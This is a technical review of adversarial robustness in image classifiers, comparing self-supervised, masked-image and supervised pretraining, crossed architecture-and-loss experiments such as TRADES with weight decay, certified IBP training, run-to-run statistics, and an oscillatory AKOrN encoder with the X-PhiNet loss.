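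For the second step, the team divided the average distance between images of different classes by the average distance between images of the same class. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.98 for the supervised contrastive network and 1.19 for the self-supervised one, as predicted. Their theoretical derivation is weaker than this measurement because it compares the areas that classes or images occupy on the sphere's surface and treats those areas as distances, which fails in high dimensions. On a sphere in 128 dimensions, a cap that covers half the surface extends 90° from its centre, and one that covers a tenth extends about 83°.

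The third step is the least certain. An attacker changes pixels, so a wide gap between classes in feature space may offer little protection if the encoder also has a large Lipschitz constant.

Later measurements also count against this step. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, measured distances within and between classes for eight encoders on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. *CÆNL* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing which images to label, reports better class geometry but almost no robustness. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its final networks correctly classified at most one of 5,000 attacked images. A test this strict could hide a small benefit, but tests at smaller perturbation budgets also showed no overall advantage over choosing images at random.

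Uniform features may help against corruptions that are not adversarial. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) added a term that rewards uniformity to supervised training, and a ResNet-18 became more robust to corrupted images, such as those with distorted brightness or shuffled patches. This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns adversarial robustness, but it is evidence against uniformity being harmful in general.

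### Downloaded ImageNet models

Gupta's team also attacked networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet. Of these, SimCLR and MoCo v3 are contrastive. SwAV sorts images into equal-sized clusters, which also spreads out their representations. BYOL and DINO use self-distillation without negatives, in which a network learns to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.25/255 | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 |
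|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.71% | 28.22% | 16.16% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 68.95% | 10.89% | 4.41% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.34% | 11.73% | 10.81% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.56% | 32.61% | 17.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 81.07% | 59.57% | 46.99% |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | 76.66% | 39.89% | 27.88% |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 77.99% | 57.95% | 51.46% |

Within each encoder, the methods that spread images evenly did worst, which Gupta's team took as support for its argument. But no self-supervised method was tested with both encoders. MoCo v3 on the transformer is 23 points ahead of SimCLR on the ResNet under AutoAttack, and that lead could come from the encoder, the method, or both. Even with the same encoder, the methods differ in extra heads, augmentation and training length as well as in the loss. The team makes no claim about whether transformers are more robust.

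A larger set of checkpoints gives a different ranking. Çağatan and colleagues attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks and a supervised one. Averaged over 18 attacks that perturb each image separately, the contrastive MoCo v3 had the highest accuracy (34.0%), while DINO, which uses no negatives, was near the bottom (27.3%). Even networks with the same kind of contrastive loss differed widely. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, accuracy was 15.9% for MoCo v1, 22.0% for MoCo v2 and 42.7% for MoCo v3. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the heads added in the later versions, but augmentation and batch size changed too. Training length probably explains little of the difference, since MoCo v3 had already reached 38.9% after 100 epochs.

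Two methods in this study, DINO and MoCo v3, are available with both kinds of encoder. Changing from ResNet-50 to a transformer of similar size raised DINO's average from 27.3% to 37.8% and lowered MoCo v3's from 34.1% to 30.4%. This would be a large interaction between encoder and loss if the training recipes had been matched, but each checkpoint was trained with its own settings.

The paper's conclusion that self-supervised networks are generally more robust than supervised ones calls for some caution. On the same 18 attacks, four of the seven self-supervised networks scored above the supervised network's 31.4% and three scored below it. Many of the attacks are weak, and one changes only a single pixel. At 0.25/255, SimCLR's accuracy was 26.8% under 40-step PGD, higher than its 24.3% under the single-step attack. That is a warning sign of gradient masking, and Gupta's PGD reduced what appears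 to be the same network to 10.9%.

### Masked-image and image-text encoders

Masked-image pretraining hides some patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares three such methods with supervised and contrastive pretraining, using a ViT-B/16 for all five networks. The masked-image methods used the same 800-epoch pretraining recipe. The pretrained networks then had 100 epochs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet, which updates both the encoder and the head.

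| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| BEiT (predicts patch codes) | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| PeCo (predicts patch codes) | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| MAE (predicts pixels) | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

MAE was clearly the weakest. The team attributes this to predicting raw pixels, which they say makes a network rely on fine detail that adversarial perturbations easily disrupt. MAE also lost more accuracy than the others when the researchers filtered fine detail out of the images, which supports this explanation. MAE and BEiT differ in slightly more than their prediction target, because BEiT's patch codes come from a separate pretrained network and may carry over some of what that network learned. The choice of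 attack also matters, since PeCo beats the supervised network by 5 points under PGD but trails it by 2.2 under AutoAttack.

MoCo v3 trailed supervised training by 19 points in Gupta's table but leads it here. Fine-tuning is a likely reason. Çağatan's team found that the rank correlation between vulnerability on ImageNet and on other datasets was 0.79 when the encoder stayed frozen but only 0.12 after fine-tuning. A ranking of frozen encoders may therefore be a poor predictor of the robustness of classifiers that people build from them.

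Differences in training data also confound comparisons that involve image-text encoders such as CLIP. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested four CLIP encoders that it describes as identical in architecture but trained on different data, and which ones were more vulnerable depended on the type of attack. A difference in robustness between a CLIP encoder and a supervised one may therefore come from the training images rather than the loss. The same problem limits Yang and Zhou's checkpoint comparison.

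### Tiny budgets and the usual budget

Let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image $x$, with $r(x)=0$ if it is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then

$$R(\varepsilon)=\Pr[r(x)>\varepsilon].$$

A gap at 1/255 means that one network has more images with $r(x)$ above 1/255. It does not show how many images have $r(x)$ above 8/255, and after standard training usually none do. Gupta's supervised contrastive network led the self-supervised one by 10.6 points at 1/255 and by 7.2 at 2/255. At 8/255, the supervised and self-supervised networks in those tests all had 0.0% accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. The FGSM figures of 27% to 39% at 8/255 in the first results table only show that a single-step attack misses most of the adversarial examples.

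Image-text training follows the same pattern. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that an unmodified CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 61.4% clean accuracy on eight datasets and scored 0.0% on every one under 100-step PGD at 4/255. Given these results, the high robust accuracy of Habibi's oscillatory encoder, which had predictive pretraining and no adversarial training, is very surprising.

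### After adversarial training

Adversarial training makes it possible to compare pretraining losses at larger perturbation budgets. Adversarial versions of contrastive learning perturb images to raise the contrastive loss. Gupta's team applied its method for removing false negatives to two of them, RoCL and ACL. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 40.8% to 43.1% with RoCL and from 39.8% to 41.3% with ACL, and clean accuracy rose by nearly 2 points in both cases. Removing false negatives therefore still improves robustness at the usual budget, but by much less than the 5.6 points gained at 1/255 after standard training.

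Another approach is to take an encoder pretrained without adversarial training and fine-tune it adversarially. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, did this at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a small collection of object photographs. Starting from CLIP gave no more robustness than starting from a network with standard ImageNet training, and both gave far less than starting from a network trained adversarially on ImageNet. When they froze a standard encoder and trained only the head on adversarial images, robust accuracy stayed below 5%.

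*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares more kinds of pretraining. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks for 50 epochs on each of six small datasets, with perturbations of up to 4/255, and tuned the settings for each network within a fixed compute budget. The table gives its results for ViT-B only. Each figure is the average of 30 accuracies, from six datasets and five test conditions: clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions. The averages are therefore higher than robust accuracy alone would be.

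| Pretraining | Pretraining data | Fine-tuned with plain adversarial training | Fine-tuned with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet-1K | 37.7% | 41.7% |
| Supervised | ImageNet-22K | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K | 35.5% | 36.4% |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| CLIP | LAION-2B (captioned web images) | 28.5% | 42.8% |

The three networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K share an architecture, and the supervised one came first among them with either fine-tuning loss. DINO came last by a wide margin, although it had been the most robust transformer in Gupta's table under AutoAttack at 0.25/255. The pretraining recipes differed, and some networks may have needed more tuning than the compute budget allowed. Even so, DINO's robustness to very small perturbations was a poor guide to how well it would respond to adversarial fine-tuning.

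Pretraining data mattered about as much as the loss, and its effect depended on the architecture. With TRADES, switching supervised pretraining from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-22K lowered ViT-B's average by 11 points but raised ConvNeXt-B's from 54.7% to 66.0%. ConvNeXt-B with CLIP pretraining averaged 64.7%, so for that architecture, image-text and supervised pretraining on large datasets gave nearly equal averages.

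## Experiments that vary architecture and loss together

The benefit of a new loss can depend on the architecture, and only a crossed experiment, which trains each architecture with each loss, can reveal this. In published crossed experiments on CIFAR-10, better architectures and better losses usually both improve robustness. But the gain from a better loss can vary by several percentage points between architectures, and the gain from a better architecture can vary as much between losses. A routine setting such as weight decay can matter more than either.

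### Main effects and interactions

The smallest crossed experiment has two architectures and two losses. Let $R_{a\ell}$ be the robust accuracy of architecture $a$ with loss $\ell$, where 0 stands for the old version and 1 for the new one. The main effect of architecture ($A$), the main effect of loss ($L$) and the interaction ($I$) are

$$A=\tfrac12\big[(R_{10}-R_{00})+(R_{11}-R_{01})\big],$$
$$L=\tfrac12\big[(R_{01}-R_{00})+(R_{11}-R_{10})\big],$$
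$$I=(R_{11}-R_{01})-(R_{10}-R_{00}).$$

$A$ is the gain from the new architecture, averaged over the two losses, and $L$ is the gain from the new loss, averaged over the two architectures. The interaction, $I$, is the gain from the new architecture with the new loss minus its gain with the old loss. Swapping the roles of architecture and loss gives the same $I$. Some textbooks divide $I$ by two, so values from different papers may not be on the same scale.

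Many studies change one factor at a time. They test the old architecture with the old loss, the new architecture with the old loss, and the old architecture with the new loss. This gives $R_{00}$, $R_{10}$ and $R_{01}$, but the interaction also depends on $R_{11}$. Suppose the three results are 50%, 52% and 53%. Without an interaction, the new architecture and new loss together would reach 52 + 53 − 50 = 55%. If they reached 58% instead, the interaction would be +3 points. If they reached 51%, it would be −4 points, and adopting both changes would give a worse result than adopting only the new loss.

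*RobustART* (2021), the ImageNet benchmark from Tang's team, has one group of models with different architectures and the same training, and another with the same architecture and different training. The team describes architecture and training as "orthogonal" factors. Varying them separately does not test whether the effect of one depends on the other.

Comparing a complete new system with an old one gives only $R_{11}-R_{00}$, which equals $A+L$, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the architecture and how much from the loss.

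Even a correctly measured main effect can be misleading if the interaction is large. A loss that adds 4 points on one network and subtracts 4 on another has a main effect of zero, even though it affects both networks.

Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If repeated runs of each combination have a standard deviation of σ, then with one run per combination, the estimate of a main effect has a standard deviation of σ and the estimate of the interaction has one of 2σ. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs. Gowal's team found a σ of 0.23 points for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which would give the interaction estimate a standard deviation of 0.46 points.

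### Weight decay, loss and width

After finding that published methods used different settings, Pang and colleagues retrained plain adversarial training and TRADES. Eight of their results cover every combination of the two losses, two network widths and two values of weight decay. All eight networks use ReLU and the same batch normalisation setting, and the table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

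| Network | Weight decay | Plain | TRADES | Gain from TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | +2.22 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | +1.64 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 49.03% | 51.18% | +2.15 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 53.26% | 54.22% | +0.96 |

With three factors, each main effect is the average of four differences. Raising the weight decay added 3.47 and 4.23 points with plain training and 2.89 and 3.04 with TRADES, so its main effect is

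$$\tfrac14(3.47+4.23+2.89+3.04)=3.4\ \text{points}.$$

The same calculation gives 1.7 points for switching to TRADES and 0.5 for doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Weight decay therefore had twice the effect of the loss and almost seven times the effect of the added width.

A mismatch in weight decay can even reverse the ranking of the losses. With the values from the TRADES code (0.0002) and from Rice's team (0.0005), TRADES loses by 1.25 points on WRN-34-10:

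$$50.94-52.19=\underbrace{(50.94-48.72)}_{\text{loss: }+2.22}+\underbrace{(48.72-52.19)}_{\text{weight decay: }-3.47}.$$

On WRN-34-20, it loses by 2.08 points. Yet TRADES wins on both networks whenever the two losses use the same weight decay. Batch normalisation doesn't explain the reversal. When TRADES also uses its original batch normalisation setting, it reaches 51.54% on WRN-34-10, which is still below 52.19%.

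The gain from TRADES was on average 0.9 points smaller at the higher weight decay. If every combination varies between runs as much as plain training did for Gowal's team, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.33 points, so it is probably real. The gain was also 0.4 points smaller on the wider network, but that could easily be chance.

With a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES added 0.45 points on ResNet-18, 1.64 on WRN-34-10 and 0.96 on WRN-34-20, so its benefit didn't rise or fall steadily with network size. Replacing ReLU with softplus helped less on larger networks. With TRADES and the original batch normalisation setting, it added 1.45 points on ResNet-18 and 0.08 on WRN-34-10, but subtracted 0.18 on WRN-34-20. Pang's team concluded that smooth activations help most when a network has little capacity.

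The effect of weight decay also varied with the training method. On WRN-34-10, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.47 points to plain adversarial training over 110 epochs. The same change added only 1.42 points to "free" adversarial training, which reuses gradient computations and ran for 24 epochs, and 1.07 points to fast single-step training, which ran for 15 epochs. Robust overfitting may explain the difference, because it began earlier with low weight decay and has less time to develop in a short run. The three methods also use different attacks, so these results can't confirm that explanation.

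### Loss and the width of the last stage

Huang and colleagues crossed architecture and loss directly. After finding that a narrower last stage improved robustness, they built WRN-34-R, whose three stages have width factors of 20, 20 and 8. They compared it with WRN-34-12, which has a width factor of 12 throughout. The two have 68 and 66 million parameters. Both trained with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART for 100 epochs, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. These are the AutoAttack results for the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10:

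| Loss | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R | Gain from WRN-34-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.18% | 50.03% | +0.85 |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | +1.63 |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | +1.27 |

The new architecture adds 1.25 points on average across the three losses. Compared with plain training, TRADES adds an average of 3.04 points across the two networks, and MART adds 2.24. The weight decay was 0.0002, and Pang's team also found that TRADES helped more at this value, so the effect of the loss might be smaller with a better training recipe.

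The interaction between architecture and the switch from plain training to TRADES is 1.63 − 0.85 = 0.78 points. Huang's team didn't report repeated runs for these networks, so its uncertainty must be estimated from other experiments. If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 0.23, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.7 points and includes zero. Pang and colleagues found a σ of 0.10 in five TRADES runs on WRN-34-10, which would narrow the interval to between 0.4 and 1.2. But five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and the same team found 0.24 at a nearly identical budget of 0.031. The interaction may therefore be just run-to-run variation.

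Other results from Huang's team also show that the interaction depends on how one measures it:

| Measurement | Gain with plain training | Gain with TRADES | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, best checkpoint | +0.85 | +1.63 | +0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, final checkpoint | +0.69 | +2.42 | +1.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD, best checkpoint | +2.26 | +1.65 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, best checkpoint | +0.78 | +0.38 | −0.40 |

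Robust overfitting makes the interaction larger at the final checkpoint. WRN-34-R with TRADES lost 2.6 points between its best and final checkpoints, while the other three combinations lost 3.1 to 3.4. Early stopping therefore removes most of the benefit that this combination shows at the end of training.

The results depend just as much on the attack. Under PGD, the new architecture seems to help plain training more than it helps TRADES, and MART is the best loss on both networks. Under AutoAttack, the architecture helps TRADES more, and TRADES is the best loss on both networks. On CIFAR-100, however, MART is the best loss on both networks under AutoAttack. The new architecture helps in every row of the table, but it works especially well with TRADES only in some.

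### Redesigned ResNets and WideResNets

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), from the RobArch team, reports a similar experiment with larger changes to the architecture. It redesigns several networks by redistributing their depth and width, changing the stem, adding squeeze-and-excitation and replacing ReLU with SiLU, while keeping the number of parameters about the same. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the redesign.

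| Network | Plain | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 49.97% | 49.91% | 47.17% |
| ResNet-50, redesigned | 50.94% | 51.23% | 49.19% |
| WRN-28-10, original | 48.45% | 51.79% | 50.30% |
| WRN-28-10, redesigned | 51.96% | 52.10% | 50.81% |

All six gains from the redesign are positive, but their sizes differ greatly, although Peng and colleagues call them consistent across training methods. On WRN-28-10, the redesign added 3.51 points with plain training and only 0.31 with TRADES, an interaction of −3.20. On ResNet-50, it added 0.35 points more with TRADES than with plain training, an interaction of +0.35.

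TRADES added 3.34 points on the original WRN-28-10 but only 0.14 on the redesigned one. Testing the loss only on the original network would therefore lead researchers to overestimate its benefit on the redesigned one.

An interaction of −3.20 is about seven times the standard deviation expected from run-to-run variation. It could mean that TRADES and the redesign remedy the same weakness, so using both adds little. Or the original WRN-28-10 may have done unusually badly with plain training, which would exaggerate the benefits of both the redesign and TRADES. Its 48.45% is lower than the result for the smaller ResNet-50, and Gowal's team reached 50.80% with the same architecture and plain training.

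On CIFAR-100, redesigning WRN-28-10 again helped much more under plain training (1.50 points) than under TRADES (0.21 points). This makes a single unlucky run a less likely explanation, but the training recipe could suit plain training of the original network badly on both datasets. Retraining the original network with plain training at several weight decays would help separate the two explanations.

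The redesign's benefit may also depend on the training data. On the much larger WRN-70-16, it added 1.94 points without synthetic images, 1.31 with one million and 0.38 with 50 million. On WRN-28-10, however, the gain was almost the same with one million synthetic images (3.45 points) as without them (3.51). The runs with synthetic images also used a different training recipe, so the data may not explain all of the change.

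### Certified training on shallow and deep networks

An experiment with certified training gives a clearer example of an interaction between architecture and loss, because the runs were repeated and the interaction has a plausible mechanism. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training estimates that loss from below. Minimising the upper bound makes it easier to prove after training that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction.

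A common way to calculate this bound is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It gives every value in the network a range and passes the ranges from layer to layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have

$$\text{midpoints } Wm+b \quad\text{and}\quad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

where $W$ contains the layer's weights, $b$ its constant terms, and $|W|$ the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each range.

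The ranges are often much too wide because IBP ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose a unit subtracts one value from another, and the two are always equal but can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The true output is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −2 to 2. Later layers multiply such errors, so deep networks have far looser bounds. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, measured the average IBP loss of untrained networks at a budget of 24/255. It was about 10⁴ for a five-layer convolutional network (CNN-5), 9 × 10⁵ for a seven-layer one (CNN-7), and 2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet-18.

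They tested whether certified training could also improve accuracy under attack. One of their losses, Exp-IBP, combines the adversarial loss and the IBP loss:

$$L_{\text{Exp-IBP}}=L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

The exponent keeps a huge bound from overwhelming the adversarial loss. With α = 0.02, the value used for PreActResNet-18, an IBP loss of 2 × 10¹⁶ multiplies the result by only about 2.

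The adversarial part of Exp-IBP uses a single-step attack. Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still resists the single-step attack but its accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero. The IBP term prevented this. De Palma and colleagues compared Exp-IBP with adversarial training that used five or ten PGD steps, again at 24/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with standard deviations over five runs.

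| Network | Exp-IBP | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | Exp-IBP minus 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 13.67 ± 1.30% | 12.39 ± 0.96% | 15.83 ± 1.05% | −2.16 |
| CNN-7 | 14.50 ± 0.81% | 13.29 ± 0.37% | 16.03 ± 0.52% | −1.53 |
| CNN-5 | 15.26 ± 0.35% | 12.94 ± 0.23% | 15.28 ± 0.58% | −0.02 |

Ten-step PGD is clearly ahead of Exp-IBP on the deepest network and level with it on the shallowest. Its lead differs by 2.14 points between the two networks, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 3.9, calculated from the five-run standard deviations. The interaction between loss and architecture is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

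The best choice of loss therefore depends on the network, especially if training time matters. An epoch of Exp-IBP takes slightly less time than one of five-step PGD, while ten-step PGD takes almost twice as long as five-step PGD. Exp-IBP gives the same robust accuracy as ten-step PGD on CNN-5 in about half the time, but on PreActResNet-18 its robust accuracy is about two points lower.

Depth may not be the only cause. PreActResNet-18 is the only one of the three networks with shortcut connections. Exp-IBP also started from weights chosen to keep the initial bounds small, while the PGD networks used the software's default initialisation. The robust accuracies are also low, considering that a classifier that gives every image the same class would score 10%.

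### Shared recipe or separate tuning

A crossed experiment can use one training recipe for every combination of architecture and loss, or tune the recipe for each. A shared recipe shows the effect of changing only the architecture or loss, but the result may hold only for that recipe, as Bai's team found with DeiT-S.

Researchers can also tune the recipe separately for each combination and compare the best results from the recipes tried. This shows which combination is best for someone who can adjust the recipe. In Pang's experiment, a shared weight decay of 0.0002 gives main effects of 2.2 points for the loss and 0.3 for width. If each combination uses the better of the two weight decays, which is 0.0005 for all four, the effects become 1.3 and 0.7. Both pairs of figures are correct, since the first measures the effects under a shared recipe and the second measures them after separate tuning.

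Tuning is essential when the loss has a coefficient whose useful range depends on the network. De Palma and colleagues also tested ForwAbs, which adds an easily computed estimate of the width of the IBP ranges to the adversarial loss. They selected coefficients of 10⁻²⁴ for PreActResNet-18, 10⁻¹⁰ for CNN-7 and 10⁻⁸ for CNN-5. For CNN-5, they had first searched only large values and chosen 10, which gave poor robust accuracy. If they had stopped there, they would have wrongly concluded that ForwAbs works poorly on this network.

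Architectural components can need tuning too. A squeeze-and-excitation block compresses the information about its channels by a chosen factor. Peng and colleagues found that stronger compression made a WideResNet less robust, and that with factors above 32 the network was less robust than with no block. Testing only a factor of 64 would therefore have made a useful component look harmful.

### Matching parameters, compute or clean accuracy

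Matching parameter counts tests whether a different arrangement of the same number of weights helps. This suits someone whose main limit is memory, but it can leave computation unmatched. WRN-34-R has only 2% more parameters than WRN-34-12, but based on their layer sizes, it needs about 19 billion multiplications per image compared with about 10 billion, because its extra filters are in the early stages. The 1.25-point main effect of this architecture may therefore come partly from nearly twice as much computation.

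Matching compute shows which combination of architecture and loss makes the best use of a fixed amount of processing. The total should include the attack steps during training and the tuning runs. If one loss takes half as long per epoch, models using it could train for twice as many epochs. Early stopping should remain available for both losses.

Clean accuracy needs different treatment because it results from training and can't be set directly. Researchers who train many networks and keep only those with similar clean accuracy may end up comparing an unusually good run of one method with an unusually bad run of another. A better approach is to vary a coefficient that trades clean accuracy for robustness, such as β in TRADES, and compare the resulting curves, which show how much robustness each method gives at the same clean accuracy.

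In Huang's experiment, WRN-34-R trained with TRADES was more robust than WRN-34-12 trained with the same loss, and it also had higher clean accuracy (86.02% compared with 84.59%). Switching WRN-34-12 from plain training to TRADES raised its robust accuracy by 2.65 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.61 points.

### Repeated runs and intervals

Repeated training runs show whether an effect appears again with different random starting weights and image orders. A single run can be misleading. One TRADES network from Pang's team scored 54.64% at a budget of 0.031, but five runs with the same settings averaged 54.28%. That difference of 0.36 percentage points is about as large as some of the interactions in their data.

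With $n$ runs of each combination, the standard deviation of a two-by-two interaction is $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same combination. If $\sigma$ is 0.23 points, an experiment needs about seven runs per combination, or 28 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 points at the 5% significance level. One run per combination would usually be enough to detect an interaction of 2 points, as long as none of the runs failed.

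Repeating the attack on the same trained network does not measure the variation from training. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, robust accuracy hardly changed. Peng's team trained each of their ImageNet networks three times and tested each copy three times, which gave nine figures per network. These nine figures count as only three independent results for estimating the variation from training, so the standard error of the average should divide by $\sqrt3$ rather than $\sqrt9$.

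The limited number of test images adds a separate uncertainty. Because all combinations are tested on the same images, the differences between them are more precise than their individual accuracies suggest. If exactly one of two networks is correct on 10% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about 0.3 percentage points. With separate test sets of that size and robust accuracies near 50%, it would be about 0.7. Calculating the smaller figure requires each network's result on every image, so researchers should publish those results along with the averages.

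Averages can also hide failed runs. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 networks with a single-step attack at 16/255 and no IBP term. Average robust accuracy was 7.13%, with a 95% interval of ±11.43 points. The interval extends below zero, which suggests that the runs don't follow a bell curve, so listing all five results would be more informative.

### Several budgets and separate validation data

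The best loss can change with the perturbation budget. De Palma and colleagues compared ten-step PGD training with training on the IBP loss alone, which uses no attack. For each budget, they trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and averaged five runs.

| Budget | IBP, clean | IBP, robust | PGD, clean | PGD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 39.37% | 29.43% | 77.07% | 40.14% |
| 16/255 | 31.65% | 21.72% | 58.44% | 21.13% |
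| 24/255 | 23.51% | 16.73% | 39.99% | 15.14% |

PGD is almost 11 points more robust than IBP at 8/255, about level with it at 16/255, and 1.6 points less robust at 24/255. IBP's clean accuracy at 24/255 is still 16 points lower, so few people would prefer it for its robustness to attacks alone. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, PGD is more robust at 24/255, with 6.15% robust accuracy to IBP's 3.78%.

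Researchers can train a new network for each budget to find out which loss to use against an attacker of that strength. They can also train at one budget and test at several to measure how well the resulting robustness extends to weaker and stronger attacks. They should state which of these they are measuring, because a loss could do well on one and badly on the other.

Separate validation data make it possible to check whether the chosen settings still work on images that played no part in choosing them. As with the choice of checkpoint, choosing settings on the test images favours the method with more settings to try. If ten settings are equally good and runs vary by 0.23 points, the best of the ten will on average look 0.35 points better than it is, an advantage that a baseline with only one setting doesn't get. Giving each combination the same number of trials reduces this bias, and retraining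 with the chosen settings and testing on new images removes it.

For the main comparisons, De Palma and colleagues held out a random 20% of the training images to tune their coefficients, then retrained on the full training set. They selected most coefficients by accuracy under AutoAttack rather than PGD. For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a single run per coefficient predicted the final results poorly, so they averaged five runs per coefficient instead.

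## An oscillatory encoder with a predictive loss

Habibi and colleagues compared two encoders, ResNet-50 and AKOrN, each with and without pretraining on the X-PhiNet loss. They trained all four classifiers without adversarial images. Under their main attack, the encoder accounts for most of the robustness, and the loss adds 11.65 points on AKOrN and nothing on ResNet-50. The evidence for the encoder's effect is fairly strong, although the effect depends on one narrow design choice. The evidence for the loss is weaker because a simple transfer attack halves its apparent gain.

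*Neuroscience-Inspired Encoding and Learning* had already paired AKOrN with PhiNet, a simpler relative of X-PhiNet, in a method intended for brain imaging, where datasets are small and noisy.

### The AKOrN encoder

AKOrN is based on the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how oscillators fall into step. Each unit is an arrow of length 1 in $N$ dimensions. With $N=2$ it is a clock hand, and its only information is the direction in which it points. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* gives the update for oscillator $x_i$ as

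$$\Delta x_i=\Omega_i x_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\|x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\|_2}.$$

The matrix $\Omega_i$ makes the oscillator rotate by itself. The vector $c_i$ comes from the image and pulls the oscillator towards a particular direction. Other oscillators also pull on it through the learned weights $J_{ij}$, either towards alignment or away from it. The projection, $\mathrm{Proj}_x(y)=y-\langle y,x\rangle x$, keeps only the part of the pull that is perpendicular to the oscillator. The factor $\gamma$ sets the step size, and the division restores the oscillator's length to 1.

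Suppose a clock hand points along (1, 0), the total pull on it is (0.6, 0.8), γ is 1, and Ω is zero. The projection leaves (0, 0.8), so the hand moves to (1, 0.8) and shrinks back to length 1. This turns it by 39°, most of the way to the pull's direction of 53°.

Habibi's network has three blocks, each with three of these updates. It has 128 channels, so with $N=2$ there are 64 oscillators at every position of the feature map. A convolution connects each oscillator to its neighbours. After each block, a readout step computes the lengths of weighted sums of oscillators. These lengths depend mainly on the oscillators' relative directions, and they become the $c_i$ of the next block. The oscillators normally start in random directions.

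Habibi's team argues that the coupling makes the network robust because neighbouring oscillators can pull a disturbed one back into line. This is plausible when a disturbance affects only a few oscillators, but an ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel at once.

### The X-PhiNet loss

Ishikawa, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *PhiNets*, built X-PhiNet on SimSiam, a self-supervised method that needs no negatives. X-PhiNet makes two altered copies of an image $x$. The encoder $f$ turns them into feature vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a small network $h$ tries to predict each vector from the other. For one image, this part of the loss is

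$$L_1=-\tfrac12\cos\big(h(z_1),\mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big)-\tfrac12\cos\big(h(z_2),\mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big),$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The stop-gradient, sg, treats its argument as a constant when the training program computes the gradient. The lowest possible value is −1, and an encoder could reach it by giving every image the same features. The stop-gradient helps to prevent this collapse.

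$L_1$ is the SimSiam loss. X-PhiNet adds a second predictor $g$, which tries to recover the features of the unaltered image:

$$L_2=\tfrac12\|g(h(z_1))-\mathrm{sg}(z)\|_2^2+\tfrac12\|g(h(z_2))-\mathrm{sg}(z)\|_2^2,\qquad z=f_{\text{long}}(x).$$

The encoder $f_{\text{long}}$ is a slowly changing copy of $f$. After every update, its weights become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the weights of $f$. In plain PhiNet, $f$ itself produces $z$. The two predictors stand for two regions of the hippocampus, and the slow encoder stands for long-term memory in the neocortex.

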